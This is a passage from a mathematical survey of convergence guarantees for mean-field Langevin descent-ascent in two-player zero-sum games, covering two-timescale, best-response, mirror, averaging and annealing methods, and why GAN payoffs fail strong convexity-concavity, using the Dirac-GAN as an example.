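They show that if the sum of the two players' chi-squared divergences from equilibrium starts small enough, it decays at a rate arbitrarily close to $2\tau c_P$, where $c_P$ is the smaller of the two players' constants. This matches the rate of Seo and colleagues, because the divergence behaves like a squared distance. The starting condition is stricter, since it excludes any finite set of particles, whose chi-squared divergence from equilibrium is infinite. But the theorem also covers unbounded domains, and the size of the neighbourhood is more explicit.

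One can read off such a size from an inequality in the proof, which An and Wang restate. Let $A$ be the sum of the two divergences. Let $Z$ be a weaker measure of the same errors, which counts them by how much mass must move, and how far, to correct them. The players' first-order effects on each other cancel in $Z$, as the mixed derivatives did in the strongly convex-concave case. What remains is

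$$\frac{dZ}{dt}\le-2\tau A+2MZ\sqrt A,$$

where $M$ bounds the mixed second derivatives of $V$. The Poincaré inequality gives $Z\le A/c_P$, so the right side is at most $-2A\,(\tau-M\sqrt{Z/c_P})$. The error $Z$ therefore shrinks to zero whenever $A$ starts below $(\tau c_P/M)^2$.

For the double-well game, this guaranteed neighbourhood is tiny. At low temperature, $\tau c_P$ is roughly the rate at which single candidates hop between the valleys, and Kramers' formula gives this rate as $0.45\,e^{-3/(4\tau)}$. With $\tau=0.05$ and $\kappa=10$, $A$ must start below about $2\times10^{-16}$ to satisfy the condition.

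The true basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to the equilibrium, is much larger. If both populations start out symmetric around zero, both means stay at zero, so the players never influence each other. Each then performs ordinary Langevin sampling of its equilibrium density and converges, however far away it started. Two tight bumps on the orbit circle forever if $\kappa$ is large and $\tau$ small enough. The equilibrium is locally stable even then, so the starting point determines whether the players converge or circle.

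### Finite populations and heavy tails

With finitely many particles, no guarantee of this kind can rest on the basin alone for all time, because random fluctuations will eventually carry the system out of any neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Seo and colleagues show that this takes very long. If $N$ particles per player start close enough to the equilibrium, then up to a time $e^{\theta N}$ for some $\theta>0$, their expected Wasserstein distance from it is at most

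$$Ce^{-\lambda t}\times(\text{initial distance})+C'N^{-\eta}.$$

The constants, including the rate $\lambda$, don't depend on $N$. In practice, the time limit doesn't matter for large $N$. If the game also has a stable cycle, the particles could move back and forth between the cycle and the equilibrium after that limit, and nobody has determined how much time they would spend near each.

The second term is a more serious limitation. For players with $n>4$ parameters, $\eta=1/n$. With a million parameters, increasing the number of particles $N$ from one to a trillion lowers $N^{-\eta}$ by only 0.003%. This slow rate partly reflects the $N^{-1/d}$ limit on how closely any $N$ points can approximate a distribution. Averages over the particles may be much more accurate, but the theorem doesn't bound them separately.

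All these exponential rates require a Poincaré inequality, which fails for heavy-tailed equilibria. An and Wang show that such equilibria can still be stable, but with slower convergence. Suppose both densities decay like $|x|^{-(d+q)}$ in $d$ dimensions, with $q>4$. If the relative error starts small and isn't concentrated too far out in the tails, the chi-squared divergence falls at least as fast as $t^{-a}$ for any $a<\frac q2-1$, though the set of allowed starts depends on $a$. For every large time $T$, there is an allowed start for which the divergence is still at least a constant times $t^{-q/2}$ between $T/2$ and $T$. With $q=10$, the guaranteed decay is almost $t^{-4}$, and no guarantee that covers all these starts can be better than $t^{-5}$. A quadratic penalty on the weights avoids the problem if the rest of the payoff is bounded, since the equilibrium densities then have Gaussian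 tails.

### What local stability means for a network

For a given network, nobody knows how large the basin is. Seo and colleagues prove that $\delta$ is positive but don't give its value. The more explicit condition on the chi-squared divergence requires the Poincaré constants of the equilibrium, which training is supposed to find. No result places a standard random initialisation inside the basin, and the double-well game shows that a start outside it can fail permanently.

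In the limit of infinitely many particles, only the equilibrium is stationary, but at low temperature a population can look settled when it isn't. Running the dynamics until they seem to settle is therefore not enough to show that they have reached equilibrium. For example, without coupling, a learner in the double-well game that starts with all its candidates in one valley at $\tau=0.05$ appears stationary almost immediately, yet the imbalance between the valleys takes about seven million units of time to fall by a factor of 2.7.

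## Which changes to the algorithm restore convergence, and at what cost?

Several modified versions of the dynamics converge without strong curvature. They rely on the fact that Langevin sampling brings a player to its best response when the opponent is fixed. In the double-well game, the players circle because each one's best response keeps changing before the player reaches it. The modified versions slow this change until the players can keep up. The slowdown required depends on how long a player takes to reach a fixed best response.

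Unless stated otherwise, the payoff $V$ below is smooth and has range $R$, its mixed second derivatives are at most $M$ in size, and the players choose from a torus with sides of length 1.

### How long it takes to reach a best response

The time depends on the log-Sobolev constant $c$ of the best response, which we call $\pi$. As at equilibrium, the highest density $p_{\max}$ of $\pi$ is at most $e^{R/\tau}$ times its lowest density $p_{\min}$. The uniform distribution on the torus satisfies the log-Sobolev inequality with constant $4\pi^2\approx39.5$, and an argument by Holley and Stroock from 1986 carries the inequality over to $\pi$. For any distribution $\mu$, let $f=\mu/\pi$. Then

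$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)=\min_{s>0}\int\big(f\log(f/s)-f+s\big)\,\pi\,dx.$$

The expression in brackets is never negative, so replacing the density $\pi$ by $p_{\max}$ can only raise the integral. The inequality for the uniform distribution then bounds the minimum by $p_{\max}/(8\pi^2)$ times $\int\|\nabla f\|^2/f\,dx$. Replacing $dx$ by $\pi\,dx/p_{\min}$ turns that integral into the relative Fisher information and again can only raise it. Together,

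$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)\le\frac{1}{8\pi^2}\,\frac{p_{\max}}{p_{\min}}\,I(\mu\,\|\,\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad c\ge4\pi^2e^{-R/\tau}.$$

Multiplying this by $\tau$ gives the same lower bound as for the convergence rate near equilibrium. For $R=1$, the guaranteed constant $c$ is 5.3 at $\tau=0.5$ and $8.1\times10^{-8}$ at $\tau=0.05$.

This is only a lower bound, but for some payoffs the relaxation rate comes close to it. Suppose the learner's payoff is $\frac12\cos(4\pi x)$, which has two valleys separated by barriers of height 1. Kramers' formula gives a relaxation rate of about $50\,e^{-1/\tau}$ at low temperature, or about $10^{-7}$ at $\tau=0.05$. The bound gives $\tau c\approx4\times10^{-9}$, which is about 25 times smaller but has the same factor $e^{-1/\tau}$.

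### Giving the players different speeds

The simplest repair multiplies the adversary's speed by a ratio $r$:

$$dY_t=r\,\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu_t}[\nabla_yV(X,Y_t)]\,dt+\sqrt{2\tau r}\,dW'_t.$$

The learner's equation stays the same, and so does the equilibrium.

Ma and Ying (2022), in *Provably convergent quasistatic dynamics for mean-field two-player zero-sum games*, studied the limit of infinite $r$, in which one player is always at its best response. The learner then descends a single functional,

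$$\Phi(\mu)=\max_\nu F_\tau(\mu,\nu)=-\tau H(\mu)+\tau\log\int e^{\bar V_\mu(y)/\tau}dy.$$

The last term is linearly convex in $\mu$ by Hölder's inequality, so the game reduces to the one-player problem that mean-field Langevin dynamics can solve. Ma and Ying proved convergence to the regularised equilibrium from any start at any positive temperature, but their theorem gives no rate. An implementation also has to approximate the best response by running the fast player for a long time between the slow player's steps.

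A finite ratio is enough. Lu (2022), in *Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games*, proved exponential convergence with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every path of the dynamics. It combines two errors:

$$A=\Phi(\mu)-\min\Phi,\qquad B=\Phi(\mu)-F_\tau(\mu,\nu)=\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\hat\nu).$$

$A$ measures how far the learner is from the best worst-case payoff, and $B$ measures how much the adversary could still gain. Let $\tilde\mu$ be the learner's best response to $\hat\nu$, and $D$ the diameter of the adversary's torus. Lu shows that

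$$\dot A\le-\tfrac{\tau^2}{2}I(\mu\,\|\,\tilde\mu)+M^2D^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\hat\nu),$$
$$\dot B\le-r\tau^2I(\nu\,\|\,\hat\nu)+\tfrac{\tau^2}{2}I(\mu\,\|\,\tilde\mu)+3M^2D^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\hat\nu).$$

The positive term in the bound on $\dot A$ appears because the learner responds to an adversary that hasn't caught up. Those in the bound on $\dot B$ appear because the learner's motion shifts the adversary's target. In $A+\frac12B$, half of the learner's progress pays for the shift. The remaining positive terms are proportional to $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\hat\nu)$, and the adversary's own sampling outweighs them if it is fast enough. By the log-Sobolev inequality,

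$$r=\frac{5M^2D^2}{\tau^2c}$$

is sufficient, and at low temperature the sum then decays at rate $\tau c/2$. (The theorem's statement of the ratio omits a factor of 2.5 that its proof needs.) A similar result holds with the learner as the fast player.

With $R=1$ and $MD=1$, the ratio $r$ is 3.7 at $\tau=0.5$ and 25 billion at $\tau=0.05$. At $\tau=0.05$, the slow player also needs about a billion units of time to reduce the Lyapunov function tenfold. Since the fast player's steps must shrink like $1/r$, the number of steps grows roughly like $e^{2R/\tau}$.

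The double-well game shows why a merely large ratio may not help. Without noise, the origin is still the only stationary point for every $r$, and it repels nearby paths. With the players at $m$ and $n$, the coupling cancels from the derivative of $m^2+n^2/r$, which shows that the paths stay bounded. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem therefore again gives a closed orbit. At large $r$, the adversary stays in one well until the learner has moved far enough to push it into the other, and then the learner turns back. To stop this cycling, noise has to carry the adversary's candidates over the barrier before the learner has moved far, but the crossing takes exponentially long at low temperature.

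### When the payoff curves the right way at long range

Lu's theorem does not cover equal speeds. An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics*, prove convergence at any finite ratio for a different class of payoffs. (This is Jianfeng Lu, while Yulong Lu wrote the 2022 paper.) The payoff has to satisfy the strong convexity-concavity condition for any two points at least a distance $\rho$ apart. At shorter distances it may curve the wrong way, by at most $m$. The theorem further requires

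$$\rho\le\sqrt{2\pi\tau/m}$$

and a weak interaction between the players. Under these conditions, the Wasserstein-1 distance to equilibrium decays exponentially. The proof runs two copies of the game and reflects the noise of one copy along the line between them, which tends to bring the copies together even where the payoff pushes them apart.

The double-well game meets the curvature condition only beyond $\rho=\sqrt{12}$, with $m=1$. The theorem therefore requires a temperature above 1.9, although the barrier between the valleys is only 0.75 high. The theorem also assumes bounded second derivatives, so one has to flatten the game's quartic growth far out. At $\tau=3$, the theorem covers couplings up to about 0.05, whereas the counterexample's coupling is at least 1. Changing the speeds doesn't relax this limit, because $r$ cancels from the condition with a suitable choice of the free weight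 in the proof.

An and Lu also argue against extreme ratios. They find that the rate is proportional to $\min(1,r)$ in continuous time, so a large $r$ brings no lasting gain and requires smaller steps. For example, in the quadratic game $\frac{x^2}{2}+2xy-\frac{3y^2}{2}$, the means converge at rate 2 for $r=1$ and at about 4.1 for $r=2.4$, but the rate then falls towards $7/3$ as $r$ grows.

### Moving part of the way to a best response

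Both players can also keep the same speed and move only gradually towards their best responses. In the best-response flow, each distribution changes by

$$\dot\mu=a(\hat\mu-\mu),\qquad\dot\nu=a(\hat\nu-\nu).$$

Best Response flow removes mass everywhere at rate $a$ and replaces it with mass distributed like the best response, so no candidate has to cross a barrier. *Entropic mean-field min-max problems via Best Response flow* (Lascu, Majka and Szpruch, 2023) proves that this flow converges exponentially for entropy-regularised games that are convex-concave in the linear sense, which includes every lifted game.

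For the lifted game, the convergence of the duality gap follows from linear convexity alone. As $\mu$ moves towards $\hat\mu$, the learner's worst-case value $F_\tau(\mu,\hat\nu)$ changes at a rate of at most $a\,(F_\tau(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)-F_\tau(\mu,\hat\nu))$. As $\nu$ moves towards $\hat\nu$, the adversary's worst-case value $F_\tau(\hat\mu,\nu)$ changes at a rate of at least $a\,(F_\tau(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)-F_\tau(\hat\mu,\nu))$. The gap is the first value minus the second, so subtracting gives

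$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{gap}(\mu,\nu)\le-a\,\mathrm{gap}(\mu,\nu).$$

The rate $a$ doesn't depend on the temperature $\tau$ or the payoff. But the flow requires samples from $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$, and Langevin sampling at low temperature can take time of order $e^{R/\tau}$.

*Symmetric Mean-field Langevin Dynamics for Distributional Minimax Problems* (Kim, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) introduces anchored best response, an algorithm based on this principle. It has an inner and an outer loop, and the current distributions converge linearly over the outer loop, without averaging over time.

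Mirror steps, also known as proximal steps, are another way of moving gradually. With step size $h$, the learner chooses the $\mu_{k+1}$ that minimises

$$h\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[\bar V_{\nu_k}]-\tau H(\mu)\big)+\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_k),$$

and the adversary does the same with the sign of the payoff reversed. If $\mu_k\propto e^{-U_k/\tau}$, the solution is $\mu_{k+1}\propto e^{-U_{k+1}/\tau}$ with

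$$U_{k+1}=\frac{U_k+h\tau\,\bar V_{\nu_k}}{1+h\tau}.$$

$U_k$ is a weighted average of the payoffs against all past opponents, with more weight on recent opponents. If the players start from the uniform distribution, the range of $U_k$ never exceeds $R$.

If the players could sample exactly, very few steps would be enough. Let $\Delta_k=\mathrm{KL}(\mu^*\|\mu_k)+\mathrm{KL}(\nu^*\|\nu_k)$. Let $S$ be the sum of the players' KL divergences between their new and old distributions, and $E$ the sum of the divergences of the new distributions from equilibrium. The two minimisation conditions, together with Pinsker's inequality, give

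$$(1+h\tau)\Delta_{k+1}\le\Delta_k-S-h\tau E+hR\sqrt{SE}.$$

At $h=4\tau/R^2$, the last three terms sum to at most zero, so each step divides $\Delta_k$ by at least $1+4\tau^2/R^2$. With $R=1$ and $\tau=0.05$, about 230 steps reduce $\Delta_k$ tenfold. Mirror-prox adds a lookahead step, like the one that made the $xy$ game converge, and this reduces the number of outer steps from order $(R/\tau)^2$ to order $R/\tau$.

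Nearly all the computation is therefore in the inner loop, which must sample from $e^{-U_k/\tau}$ at every step. The algorithm must also store samples of past opponents to compute the gradient of $U_k$. Hsieh and colleagues used this kind of mirror descent for GANs and proved convergence rates for the idealised version, but not for the practical version with a sampling loop. In 2024, Ding, Dong and colleagues published PAPAL, a particle-based primal-dual algorithm with its own convergence analysis.

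### Responding to the opponent's history

Averaging can replace the inner loop. Each player follows the same dynamics as before, but takes its gradient against a weighted average of the other's past distributions. Kim and colleagues' averaged-gradient method gives the distribution at time $s$ a weight proportional to a power of $s$, and runs both players at the same speed. They prove that the time-averaged distributions converge to the equilibrium at a polynomial rate in time. They also prove a uniform-in-time bound on the error from using finitely many particles, which is difficult because each particle's motion depends on the whole history of the game.

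Lu and Monmarché (2025), in *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics*, obtained an exponential rate by letting old distributions fade exponentially. Each player responds to the opponent's memory distribution, which follows

$$\dot{\bar\mu}=a(\mu-\bar\mu),\qquad\dot{\bar\nu}=a(\nu-\bar\nu).$$

If $a$ is small, the targets barely move while the players sample, so $\mu$ stays close to the best response to $\bar\nu$. The memories then approximately follow the best-response flow, along which the duality gap decays. The proof adds up the KL divergences of each player's current and memory distributions from its present target and shows that the total decays exponentially.

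Averaging by itself doesn't damp rotation. In the noiseless $xy$ game on the plane, players who respond to exponentially fading memories spiral outward for every $a>0$, because they react too late. At $a=0.1$, their distance from the origin grows like $e^{0.18t}$. Averaging helps only if each player would settle against a fixed opponent faster than the memory changes.

The theorem therefore limits $a$. In terms of the log-Sobolev constant $c$,

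$$a\le\frac{2\tau c}{53\,\max\big(1,\,(M/2\tau c)^2\big)},$$

and the guaranteed rate is the smaller of $\tau c$ and $a/4$. (Lu and Monmarché express $c$ through the largest absolute value of the payoff, which agrees with the range $R$ if the payoff's minimum is zero.) At low temperature the limit on $a$ is proportional to $c^3$, so the rate falls like $e^{-3R/\tau}$. With $R=1$ and $M=2$, it is 0.025 at $\tau=0.5$ and $6\times10^{-28}$ at $\tau=0.05$.

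The guarantee covers the current distributions as well as the averages, and it extends to more than two players if the game is a sum of pairwise zero-sum games. A program could store the memory as a second population of particles and overwrite a small random fraction of it with current particles at each step. Lu and Monmarché leave open whether the error from using finitely many particles stays bounded over time.

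### Finite steps and noisy gradients

The Lu and Lu–Monmarché theorems are in continuous time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Mean-Field Langevin Stochastic Descent-Ascent for Distributional Minimax Optimization*, analyse an algorithm with finite steps and random gradient estimates, such as those from a batch of training data. The learner moves first, and the adversary responds to its new distribution:

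$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta_x\big(g_k+\tau x_k\big)+\sqrt{2\eta_x\tau}\,\zeta_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\eta_y\big(h_k-\tau y_k\big)+\sqrt{2\eta_y\tau}\,\zeta'_k.$$

$g_k$ and $h_k$ are unbiased estimates of the payoff gradients, and $\zeta_k$ and $\zeta'_k$ are standard Gaussian vectors. The regulariser is the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian instead of the entropy, which adds the terms $\tau x_k$ and $\tau y_k$. These terms pull the parameters towards zero, which allows the players to choose from unbounded spaces.

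The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The starting distributions have finite third moments and a finite regularised payoff.
- The payoff is convex-concave in the linear sense and sufficiently smooth. For a lifted game, it is enough that $V$ and its derivatives up to fourth order are bounded.
- All the Gibbs distributions satisfy the log-Sobolev inequality with a common constant $c$. For a bounded payoff, $c=e^{-R/\tau}$ works.
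- The errors of the gradient estimates have bounded fourth moments.

In a lifted game, the temperature must also be below $1/(2M^2)$. The last iterate then reaches a Lyapunov error of $\varepsilon$ in order $\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon$ steps. Liu and colleagues compare this with order $\varepsilon^{-1-O(1/c)}$ steps for the stochastic version of Kim and colleagues' averaged-gradient method, where the exponent becomes very large in magnitude when $c$ is small.

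This is an improvement, but the constant multiplying $1/\varepsilon$ is large. The theorem requires the learner's step to be at most $\tau c/5$ times the adversary's, so this is again a two-speed method. At $R=1$ and $\tau=0.05$, the adversary's steps must be at least about 50 billion times larger. Solving the theorem's error formula for the step sizes gives a number of steps proportional to $1/(\tau c)^4$, a factor of about 50,000 at $\tau=0.5$ and $10^{40}$ at $\tau=0.05$. The constants also grow with the square of the number of parameters. The analysis assumes infinitely many particles, so these counts don't account for the error from using a finite number.

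### Reweighting candidates

In *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2020) propose getting around the barriers by giving each candidate a weight as well as a position. Gradient steps move the positions, while the weights of candidates that do better than average grow exponentially. Mass can then move from one valley to another without crossing the hill between them, as long as some candidates already occupy both valleys.

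The method uses neither noise nor entropy. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the time-averaged distributions reach a duality gap of at most $\varepsilon$ in the original game at a specified time, provided that the particles' positions change slowly enough relative to their weights. But the proof requires a starting density that is positive everywhere. A finite population meets a comparable condition only if the number of particles is exponential in the number of parameters, so the method replaces a long waiting time with a large population. The theorem treats the particles' movement as a small disturbance, although Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found that faster movement worked better in practice.

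### How low does the temperature have to be?

A high temperature avoids the exponential factors but moves the regularised equilibrium away from those of the original game. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that its duality gap in the original game is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\tau\le\frac{\varepsilon}{4\log\!\Big(\dfrac{2(1-v)}{v}\Big(\dfrac{2R}{\varepsilon}-1\Big)\Big)},$$

where $v$ is the volume of a ball of radius $\varepsilon/(2G)$, as a fraction of the whole domain, and $G$ is a Lipschitz constant of the payoff.

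The form of this bound comes from comparing the learner's equilibrium distribution, which minimises average payoff minus $\tau$ times entropy, with a uniform distribution on a small ball of radius $\delta$ and volume $v_\delta$ around the learner's best single choice. The uniform distribution's average payoff is at most $G\delta$ above that choice's payoff, and its entropy is $\log v_\delta$. No distribution on a domain of volume 1 has positive entropy, so the learner's equilibrium payoff is at most $G\delta+\tau\log(1/v_\delta)$ above the best. Adding the same bound for the adversary and choosing $\delta=\varepsilon/(4G)$ gives a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ whenever $\tau\le\varepsilon/(4\log(1/v_\delta))$.

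The bound on the temperature depends on dimension through the volume of the ball. For $d$ parameters, $v$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^d$, so its logarithm grows in magnitude at least in proportion to $d$. With $R=G=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.0043 for one parameter per player, 0.00077 for ten and about $3\times10^{-9}$ for a million.

A better proof couldn't remove this dependence, because in $d$ independent copies of the quadratic game, the regularised equilibrium has a gap of exactly $d\tau$ in the original game. With a million parameters per player, a gap of 0.1 then requires $\tau=10^{-7}$. Low temperatures don't slow convergence in that game because it has strong curvature, but they can in a game with several valleys.

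Combining this bound with the log-Sobolev constant gives the trade-off. With one parameter per player and $R=G=1$, a gap of 0.5, half the payoff's range, allows $\tau=0.07$. At the guaranteed rate $\tau c$, sampling a fixed target then takes about 1.4 million units of time per tenfold reduction in distance. For a gap of 0.1, the time is more than $10^{102}$ units. In general, the exponent $R/\tau$ is of order $dR/\varepsilon$, up to logarithms. These are worst-case guarantees, and they give little information about games whose barriers are much lower than $R$.

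### Lowering the temperature during training

Annealing starts at a high temperature, where the players move easily between valleys, and cools them slowly. Lu proves that the two-speed dynamics then converge to equilibrium of the original game if, at late times,

$$\tau_t=\frac{\xi}{\log t},\qquad\xi>R,$$

and the speed ratio grows like $t^{R/\xi}/(\log t)^2$. At this temperature, $e^{-R/\tau_t}$ equals $t^{-R/\xi}$. Its integral over all time is infinite because $\xi$ is greater than $R$, so the players have enough time to follow the moving equilibrium. With faster cooling they could freeze in the wrong valleys.

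The duality gap in the original game falls like $\log\log t/\log t$. Even with a leading constant of 1, this bound reaches 0.1 only at about $t=3\times10^{15}$ and 0.01 at about $t=10^{281}$. The constant also grows with the number of parameters. Annealing removes the need to choose a final temperature in advance, but reaching a temperature $\tau$ still takes time $e^{\xi/\tau}$.

Lu and Monmarché prove the same order of convergence for fading memories when both players move at the same speed. Their temperature schedule has the form $\xi/\log t$, where $\xi$ is at least 12 times the largest absolute payoff, so the temperature falls much more slowly.

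The table compares the methods at a fixed temperature and adds the annealed one. The exponentials are worst-case bounds for low temperatures.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two speeds (Lu) | Smooth payoff on a torus | Exponential convergence | Speed ratio and time both grow like $e^{R/\tau}$ |
| Any finite speed ratio (An and Lu) | Right curvature at long range, weak interaction | Exponential convergence | Temperature has a lower limit |
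| Best-response flow (Lascu, Majka and Szpruch) | Convex-concave in the linear sense | Exponential convergence | Sampling each best response takes up to order $e^{R/\tau}$ |
| Averaged gradients (Kim and colleagues) | Convex-concave in the linear sense, log-Sobolev inequality | Polynomial convergence of time averages | Players must remember past distributions |
| Fading memory (Lu and Monmarché) | Smooth payoff on a torus | Exponential convergence at equal speeds | Rate falls like $e^{-3R/\tau}$ |
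| Stochastic finite steps (Liu and colleagues) | Bounded derivatives, log-Sobolev inequality | Error $\varepsilon$ in order $\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon$ steps | Steps grow like $e^{4R/\tau}$; no bound for finite populations |
| Annealed two speeds (Lu) | Smooth payoff on a torus | Convergence to equilibrium without entropy | Gap falls only like $\log\log t/\log t$ |

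## Is a GAN's payoff ever strongly convex-concave in its parameters?

The convergence theorem requires a GAN's payoff to be strongly convex in the generator's parameters $x$ and strongly concave in the discriminator's parameters $y$. Ordinary GANs don't meet this requirement. Penalizing the weights can make the payoff strongly convex-concave, but a penalty strong enough to satisfy the theorem leaves networks of little practical use.

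### Swapping two hidden units

Exchanging the incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights of two hidden units in the same layer of a fully connected network gives a different point in parameter space but the same function. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) shows that if all units in a layer differ, hidden layers with $n_1,n_2,\dots$ units give $n_1!\,n_2!\cdots$ equivalent points. A single layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) notes that convolutional networks have the same symmetry when two filters are swapped.

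If $V$ is strictly convex in $x$, it has at most one minimiser against a fixed discriminator. Swapping two units in the same layer of the generator gives another set of weights with the same payoff, so the swap must leave the minimiser unchanged, and the two units must have identical weights. This holds for every pair, so all units in a layer are the same. In a fully connected generator, the first hidden layer then computes a single number from the noise, and the output depends on the noise only through that number. The best generator would therefore produce images along one curve. By the same argument, strict concavity in $y$ means that the best discriminator's output depends only on one weighted sum of an image's pixels.

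Strong convexity implies, even less plausibly, that averaging the weights of any two different units would always improve a generator, whatever the units had learned. Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the weights of the two units. Halfway between the network and a copy with these units swapped, both units have the average weights, and strong convexity puts the payoff there at least $\frac{\alpha}{4}\|u_a-u_b\|^2$ below its value at the original network.

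Two rectified linear units can represent the critic $f(s)=|s|$, the best response in Farnia and Ozdaglar's Gaussian example, as $\max(s,0)+\max(-s,0)$. Their incoming weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the units leaves the critic unchanged, but averaging the parameters of the original and swapped copies makes both incoming weights 0, so the resulting critic is zero everywhere. If the data have standard deviation 2 and the generated points 1, the payoff is about 0.80 at both copies and 0 halfway between them, where concavity would require at least 0.80.

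Fixing an order for the units, say by their biases, keeps one copy of every network but does not make strong convexity possible. The curvature at a swapped copy equals the curvature at the original, so a smooth payoff that curves upward by $\alpha$ throughout the ordered region would do so everywhere, which the earlier argument rules out.

Weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to a player's loss, doesn't break the symmetry either, because the sum doesn't depend on the order of the units. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* has an example with two weights:

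$$(w_1+w_2-1)^2+\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

Without decay, every point on the line $w_1+w_2=1$ is a minimiser. Any $\lambda>0$ makes the loss strongly convex, and its only minimiser is $w_1=w_2=1/(2+\lambda)$.

The argument does not apply to networks with one unit per layer, or to models that are linear in their parameters, such as a critic that only weights fixed features. These GANs have other problems, which appear even with one parameter per player.

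### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, introduced the Dirac-GAN as a minimal example of unstable training. All the data lie at 0, the generator outputs the single point $x$, and the discriminator gives a point $s$ the score $ys$. The payoff is

$$V(x,y)=f(xy)+f(0),$$

where $f(t)=t$ corresponds to the Wasserstein GAN and $f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$ to the original GAN. (High scores here mean "fake", but reversing the sign gives the same game.)

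With $f(t)=t$ this is the $xy$ game, which has no curvature. The original loss is worse because it makes the payoff concave in $x$, the minimising player's parameter. The second derivative in $x$ is $y^2f''(xy)$, and $f''$ lies between $-\frac14$ and 0. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, found that with a linear generator and a linear discriminator with biases, the payoff is also concave in both players' parameters, even arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

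Plain descent-ascent circles the origin for either loss, because $f'(xy)$ only changes the speed of the rotation. Mescheder and colleagues explain the cycle by the discriminator's slope, which increases while the generator is on one side of the data. The slope is largest just as the generator reaches the data, so it pushes the generator past the data to the other side.

A gradient penalty discourages steep slopes. It subtracts $\frac\gamma2$ times the mean squared gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to its input. In the Dirac-GAN that gradient is $y$ everywhere, so with $f(t)=t$ the payoff becomes

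$$V(x,y)=xy-\frac\gamma2y^2.$$

The flow is $\dot x=-y$, $\dot y=x-\gamma y$, and its matrix has eigenvalues

$$-\frac\gamma2\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-1}.$$

Both eigenvalues have negative real parts for every $\gamma>0$, so the players converge to the equilibrium. At $\gamma=0.1$ their distance from it shrinks roughly like $e^{-0.05t}$. Convergence is fastest at $\gamma=2$, where the rate is about 1 and the rotation stops. With a larger penalty the discriminator responds too weakly, and at $\gamma=10$ the rate falls to about 0.1. For finite steps with $\gamma<2$, both eigenvalues of the update have squared magnitude $1-\eta\gamma+\eta^2$, so the iterates converge if the step size $\eta$ is below $\gamma$.

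The theorem's assumption still fails, since the curvature in $x$ is zero. The players converge because the squared distance $x^2+y^2$ changes at the rate $-2\gamma y^2$. It falls whenever the discriminator's slope $y$ is nonzero, and if $y$ is zero while $x$ is not, the rotation immediately makes $y$ nonzero. Curvature in $y$ alone is enough here only because the interaction passes its effect on to $x$.

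### No equilibrium without confinement

That mechanism doesn't work for populations. With noise, a candidate generator in the penalised Dirac-GAN follows $dX=-\mathbb{E}[Y]\,dt+\sqrt{2\tau}\,dW$. The players' means still spiral into the origin, and the discriminators' variance settles at $\tau/\gamma$. But the drift $-\mathbb{E}[Y]$ is the same for every generator, so it moves the population without narrowing it. The generators therefore spread out forever, as in the $xy$ game without a penalty, and there is still no regularised equilibrium.

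The original GAN has this problem with any architecture. Its payoff is an average of logarithms of probabilities, so it is never positive. The generator's Gibbs density is therefore proportional to

$$e^{-\bar V_\nu(x)/\tau}\ge1$$

for every $x$, whatever the discriminator population $\nu$. If the parameters can be any real numbers, the integral is infinite. There is no best response for the generator, and hence no regularised equilibrium, at any temperature. A Wasserstein GAN with clipped critic weights has the same problem if its images have bounded pixel values, since its payoff is then bounded as $x$ varies. Clipping confines only the critic.

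When Hsieh and colleagues derive their algorithm for GANs, they avoid the issue by starting both players from a uniform distribution over parameters. Such a distribution exists only on a bounded set.

A bounded domain for both players makes the integrals finite. Weight decay does too, provided the averaged payoff doesn't fall faster than the decay rises. A generator with three linear layers can violate this condition because its output can grow like the cube of its weights. Generating only images with bounded pixel values prevents this, as long as the discriminators' average output on those images is finite.

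Quadratic penalties on both players bring the Dirac-GAN within the theorem, as they did for the $xy$ game:

$$V(x,y)=xy+\frac\lambda2x^2-\frac\gamma2y^2,$$

with $\alpha=\min(\lambda,\gamma)$. The regularised equilibrium now exists and consists of the Gaussians $\mathcal N(0,\tau/\lambda)$ and $\mathcal N(0,\tau/\gamma)$. Light penalties make the guarantee expensive. With $\lambda=\gamma=0.01$, the condition number is about 100, and the recipe of Cai and colleagues requires 270 billion particles per player for a KL error of 0.1.

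### How strong the weight decay must be

The two penalties affect the solution differently. Move the data in the Dirac-GAN from 0 to a point $a$, so that the interaction term becomes $y(x-a)$. Setting both gradients to zero gives

$$x^*=\frac{a}{1+\lambda\gamma},\qquad y^*=-\frac{\lambda a}{1+\lambda\gamma}.$$

Without weight decay on the generator, $x^*=a$ for every $\gamma$, because the gradient penalty is zero when the discriminator is flat. Weight decay pulls the generator towards zero, so at equilibrium the discriminator has a nonzero slope that balances this pull. With $\lambda=\gamma=0.1$ the generator ends up 1% short of the data, and with $\lambda=\gamma=1$ it ends up halfway between zero and the data.

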